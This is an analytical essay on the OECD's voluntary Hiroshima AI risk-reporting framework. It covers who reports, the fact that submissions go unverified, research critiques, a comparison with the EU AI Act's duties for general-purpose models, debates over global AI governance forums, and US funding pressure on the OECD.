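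Many of the other participants are not developers of advanced AI in the usual sense. They include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea. They can take part because the framework is also open to organisations that only use AI. This may help good practice spread, but it makes the total number of reports a poor guide to how much of the most advanced AI development the framework covers.

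National governments' enthusiasm may matter too. Nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japan, whose G7 presidency had produced the code, and none came from France. In 2026, when France held the presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, nine of the first 31 came from France.

More than 50 organisations promised in May 2026 to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's list by 19 November. The OECD first encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. It will now include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027, so some of the missing reports may simply be late.

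### What the organisations reported

The organisations supply all the answers themselves. Under the 2025 rules, the OECD Secretariat checked that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had provided working links, but it did not check whether the answers were true. According to the current notice on the OECD's website, staff do not review, screen or verify submissions before publication.

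In September 2025 the OECD (2025) announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It cited adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and the use of AI tools to examine how models behave. The analysis behind the announcement, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered the 20 organisations that had reported by then. It is good evidence of what those organisations were willing to describe in public, but much weaker evidence that their systems had become safer.

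Version 2.0 produced more precise results. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents. *Governing agentic AI*, an OECD post by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi from 1 December, reports that 20 of those 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks that agents create, and 16 explained how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime.

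Only eight of the 26 described looking beyond the model to the system around it, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. That is low, given how much an agent's risks depend on what it has permission to do. One of the eight was a business with fewer than ten employees, which checks what each AI tool could do without human action. The other 18 may do something similar without having mentioned it, and the OECD has no power to make them disclose it.

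## Where critics disagree and what the evidence shows

Critics who want binding rules say the OECD's main flaw is that it can't make companies disclose anything. Other critics think the OECD is the wrong forum, because China and most developing countries belong to neither the organisation nor GPAI. The US administration rejects global governance of AI, although the United States is the OECD's largest funder and still a member of GPAI. The OECD can't satisfy all of these critics at once. For instance, it would probably lose American support if it adopted a binding regime.

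### Whether voluntary reports change what companies do

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to manage their risks and answer to a regulator. Some campaigners want something similar internationally. In September 2025 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, helped launch a call for governments to agree "red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

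Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) made a milder criticism in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They see the Hiroshima reports as a real advance, but think public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure that companies manage risk thoroughly. They work mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research and advocacy organisations, and one of them, Karen Kornbluh, is a former US ambassador to the OECD.

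The OECD responds that outsiders can now see much more than before. When it published the first reports, it said they offered "unprecedented transparency" into how leading developers manage risk. That may well be true, since no earlier international scheme had used the same questions for so many of them.

Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the scheme. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. A reader comparing two developers' reports could therefore be comparing one company's general policy with another's account of a single product.

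Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. Many described adversarial testing, but few gave error rates or benchmark results that would show how well it worked. Some of the largest model developers gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed readers to their own published documents instead. The lack of detail was partly due to the questionnaire, which often covered whether an organisation did something but not how.

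There is some evidence of change inside companies. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Many said that preparing the answers made departments talk to each other and clarified who was responsible for what. Some only needed to rearrange published material, while others had to collect new information.

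Most of the people who gave these accounts wrote the reports themselves, and seven of the 11 companies interviewed were Japanese. The other eight organisations, including Anthropic, did not give interviews. Better co-ordination also does not necessarily make a model safer.

Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in June 2025, and some objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from volunteering, and that audits might work better outside the scheme. The OECD wants the reports to be comparable but also needs companies to keep submitting them, and a company that expects to compare badly can stay away.

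Version 2.0 deals with some of these complaints. The new questionnaire has separate guidance for developers and users of AI and a mix of structured and open questions, both of which Bogen and colleagues had asked for. They also wanted reports to state which parts an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was and what they found. The OECD still does not verify any of the information in the reports.

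No independent study appears to have measured whether reporting changes how companies manage risks. Researchers could start by comparing the reports of the 15 or more organisations that reported in both 2025 and 2026, but the questions changed between those years, so fuller answers may only reflect better questions. A more convincing study would track decisions, such as delaying a release or adding a safety test, at companies that report and at similar ones that don't. That would require access to internal records.

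### One reporting question and the matching EU duty

The difference between the two approaches is clearest in how an organisation decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable". The closest duty in the AI Act is in Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, test their models adversarially, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

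A code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks fall within that limit. They send their safety frameworks and reports on individual models to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

| | Hiroshima reporting framework 2.0 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
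| Who answers | Eligible organisations that volunteer | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk in the EU market |
| What they do | Explain how they judge a risk "unreasonable" | Assess the risk and mitigate it |
| Who sees the answer | Anyone | Mainly the AI Office |
| Who can check it | No one at the OECD does | The AI Office |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

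The law gives a regulator more information than the Hiroshima scheme does, but may give the public less. This is the best argument for keeping both, and some supporters of binding rules accept it. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter argue in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a guest post from September 2026, that the voluntary framework can complement EU regulation. They cite work by CeSIA, which compared the questions in version 2.0 with the Act and its code of practice. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern requirements covered by the EU regime, and that 58% of those align strongly or partially.

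That is slightly under half of all the questions. Ségerie and Salter present the overlap as good news for companies, which can reuse evidence they have already prepared for the EU. But for a company with no EU obligations, the overlap saves no work and adds no pressure.

The voluntary scheme is weakest with companies that decline to take part. Seventeen organisations joined the task force that helped shape the original framework, but fewer than half had submitted a report at the time of Bogen and colleagues' assessment. According to Ema and colleagues, Meta was among the 17 and still had no report on the OECD's list in November 2026. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, Article 55 applies even if the company does not want to report.

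None of this proves that the EU's duties make models safer. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge. A fair comparison would need several years of cases in which the AI Office asked for changes, along with evidence that the companies would not have made them anyway.

### Whether a small membership can set standards for others

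Critics who want a more universal forum point to the countries left out of existing ones. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, were party to none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined, which included the OECD AI Principles. China wants a different forum for its own reasons. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give China a founder's role that it cannot have at the OECD.

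In November 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", citing dangers to the economy, democracy and human dignity, as well as biological threats, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). Canada is an OECD member and co-founded GPAI, so his remark suggests that GPAI has not filled this gap, though it does not mean that he would prefer the UN.

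In August 2025 the UN General Assembly began building an alternative by creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all UN members. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. This gives countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh a place in the discussion, but it creates no binding rules. A universal forum with enforceable duties would require a treaty, which is much harder to agree among the UN's 193 members than among the OECD's 38.

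That difficulty is part of the OECD's defence. The OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026), which Finland issued after the June meeting of ministers, describes the organisation as a trusted forum for "like-minded countries" to learn from one another. It also calls for continued work on AI "at the OECD and globally", which leaves room for the UN. The membership may also grow, as Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand are in the process of joining.

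The G7 has also tried to widen support for its code without adding members to the OECD. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in the Hiroshima Friends Group, whose members endorse the process, which is more than GPAI has. But the 24 reports they studied came from organisations in eight countries: Japan, the United States, Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea.

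European law uses the OECD's definition of AI, which is the best evidence that others adopt OECD standards. But 22 of the EU's 27 countries are OECD members, so this mainly shows that the OECD's own members find the definition useful when they legislate together. It is much weaker evidence about countries outside the OECD.

No independent study seems to separate the OECD's influence on non-member countries from the EU's. A ministry in Africa or Southeast Asia that copies the OECD's definition of AI may have found it in the EU's AI Act. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare successive drafts of national laws and ask the officials who wrote them which texts they used. It would also help to know how many countries considered the OECD's wording and rejected it, but the OECD has little reason to collect those cases.

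### What the United States objects to

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In January 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that many international organisations "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty", The Jerusalem Post reported. He was explaining a decision to leave 66 of them and was not talking about AI in particular.

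*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, does not list the OECD or GPAI. It does list the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which deal with digital policy and are not UN bodies. The administration's objections therefore extend beyond the UN, and it is not necessarily comfortable with small groups of allies. President Trump also states in his memorandum that his review of further findings "remains ongoing".

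The administration has kept working with allies on AI. Ministers from the G7, which includes the United States, agreed on a declaration in Paris on 29 May 2026 with commitments on AI safety and adoption, according to the G7 (2026). A week later, officials from the State Department and the White House's National Economic Council were in Paris for the OECD ministerial meeting, where USCIB, an American business group, photographed them with business representatives. American officials seem willing to discuss AI in international forums as long as these cannot tell the United States what to do, which is true of the OECD.

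### Funding and the quarrel over tax

The United States paid 18.3% of the OECD's core budget in 2023, according to the OECD. The next largest contributors were Japan (8.5%) and Germany (7.6%). Tax Notes (2024) reported the same US share for the 2024 core budget of €229.9 million, which makes the US contribution about €42 million. The 22 members that belong to the EU, and are therefore bound by the AI Act, together paid 42% in 2023. That is more than twice the US share, but each government paid from its own budget.

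Republicans in the House of Representatives have repeatedly tried to end American payments to the OECD over its positions on tax. A House spending bill in June 2024 allotted the OECD nothing. In July 2025 House Republicans proposed another cut because the OECD had promoted a global minimum tax and supported plans for digital taxes, according to Financial News' *US Leaving International Organizations One After Another... Pulling Out of OECD Too?* (2025), citing the Financial Times. The article also reported that Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, had recommended leaving the OECD.

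Cormann replied that the United States was "an important founding member" and that the OECD was an important place for market-based democracies to shape economic policy and set standards. He defended the whole organisation without singling out its work on AI. That was probably sensible, since the Republicans weren't complaining about AI, but it also means a dispute over corporate tax could take money away from the AI division.

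The pressure continued in 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8595* (2026) would provide $310.2 million for dues to all international organisations in the 2027 financial year. Combined funding for these dues and peacekeeping contributions would be $1.8 billion lower than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2027*. The committee's summary does not mention the OECD. The committee later announced that the House had passed the bill, but House approval alone does not make it law.

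If the United States stopped paying, the Secretariat would lose nearly a fifth of its core income. The effect on AI work is harder to predict, because voluntary contributions and outside grants also pay for some of it. The OECD could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing the AI division's budget by source and listing which members have paid their current dues.

### How ministers treated AI in June 2026

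The ministerial meeting of 3 and 4 June is a recent but imperfect test of whether the Secretariat can lead while its main funders disagree. AI was less prominent than a year earlier. The 2025 agenda included a session on AI governance and global collaboration (OECD, 2025). In 2026 the nearest equivalent was a session on industrial policies for digital and emerging technologies.

Ministers "noted" three pieces of AI work, according to the OECD (2026): guidance on due diligence for responsible AI, a pilot of the AI Policy Toolkit, and a report matching AI capabilities to occupations. In diplomatic language, noting a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it. They "welcomed" a new Recommendation on quantum technologies, not AI. Finland's statement supported the AI Principles and the Hiroshima process, but Finland issued it under its sole responsibility, so it does not prove that the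 United States or any other member agreed with the wording.

The missing session may not mean much, because the theme of the meeting was industrial policy and governments had revised the AI Recommendation only two years earlier. The quantum Recommendation suggests that members can still reach consensus on a new technology, including with an American administration that distrusts international organisations. Quantum computing is a much easier subject, though, because the EU and the United States haven't already taken opposite positions on how strictly to regulate it.

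The Secretariat can still present reports, tools and guidance to ministers when its largest funders disagree. It is unclear whether it can get governments to agree on anything new about AI, and no independent study has examined how the disagreement has affected its work. Governments rarely publish records of the negotiations, which would show which proposals officials dropped because they expected the United States or an EU country to object. The clearest public test would be an attempt to add a demanding new provision to the AI Recommendation, such as one on independent checks of what developers report.
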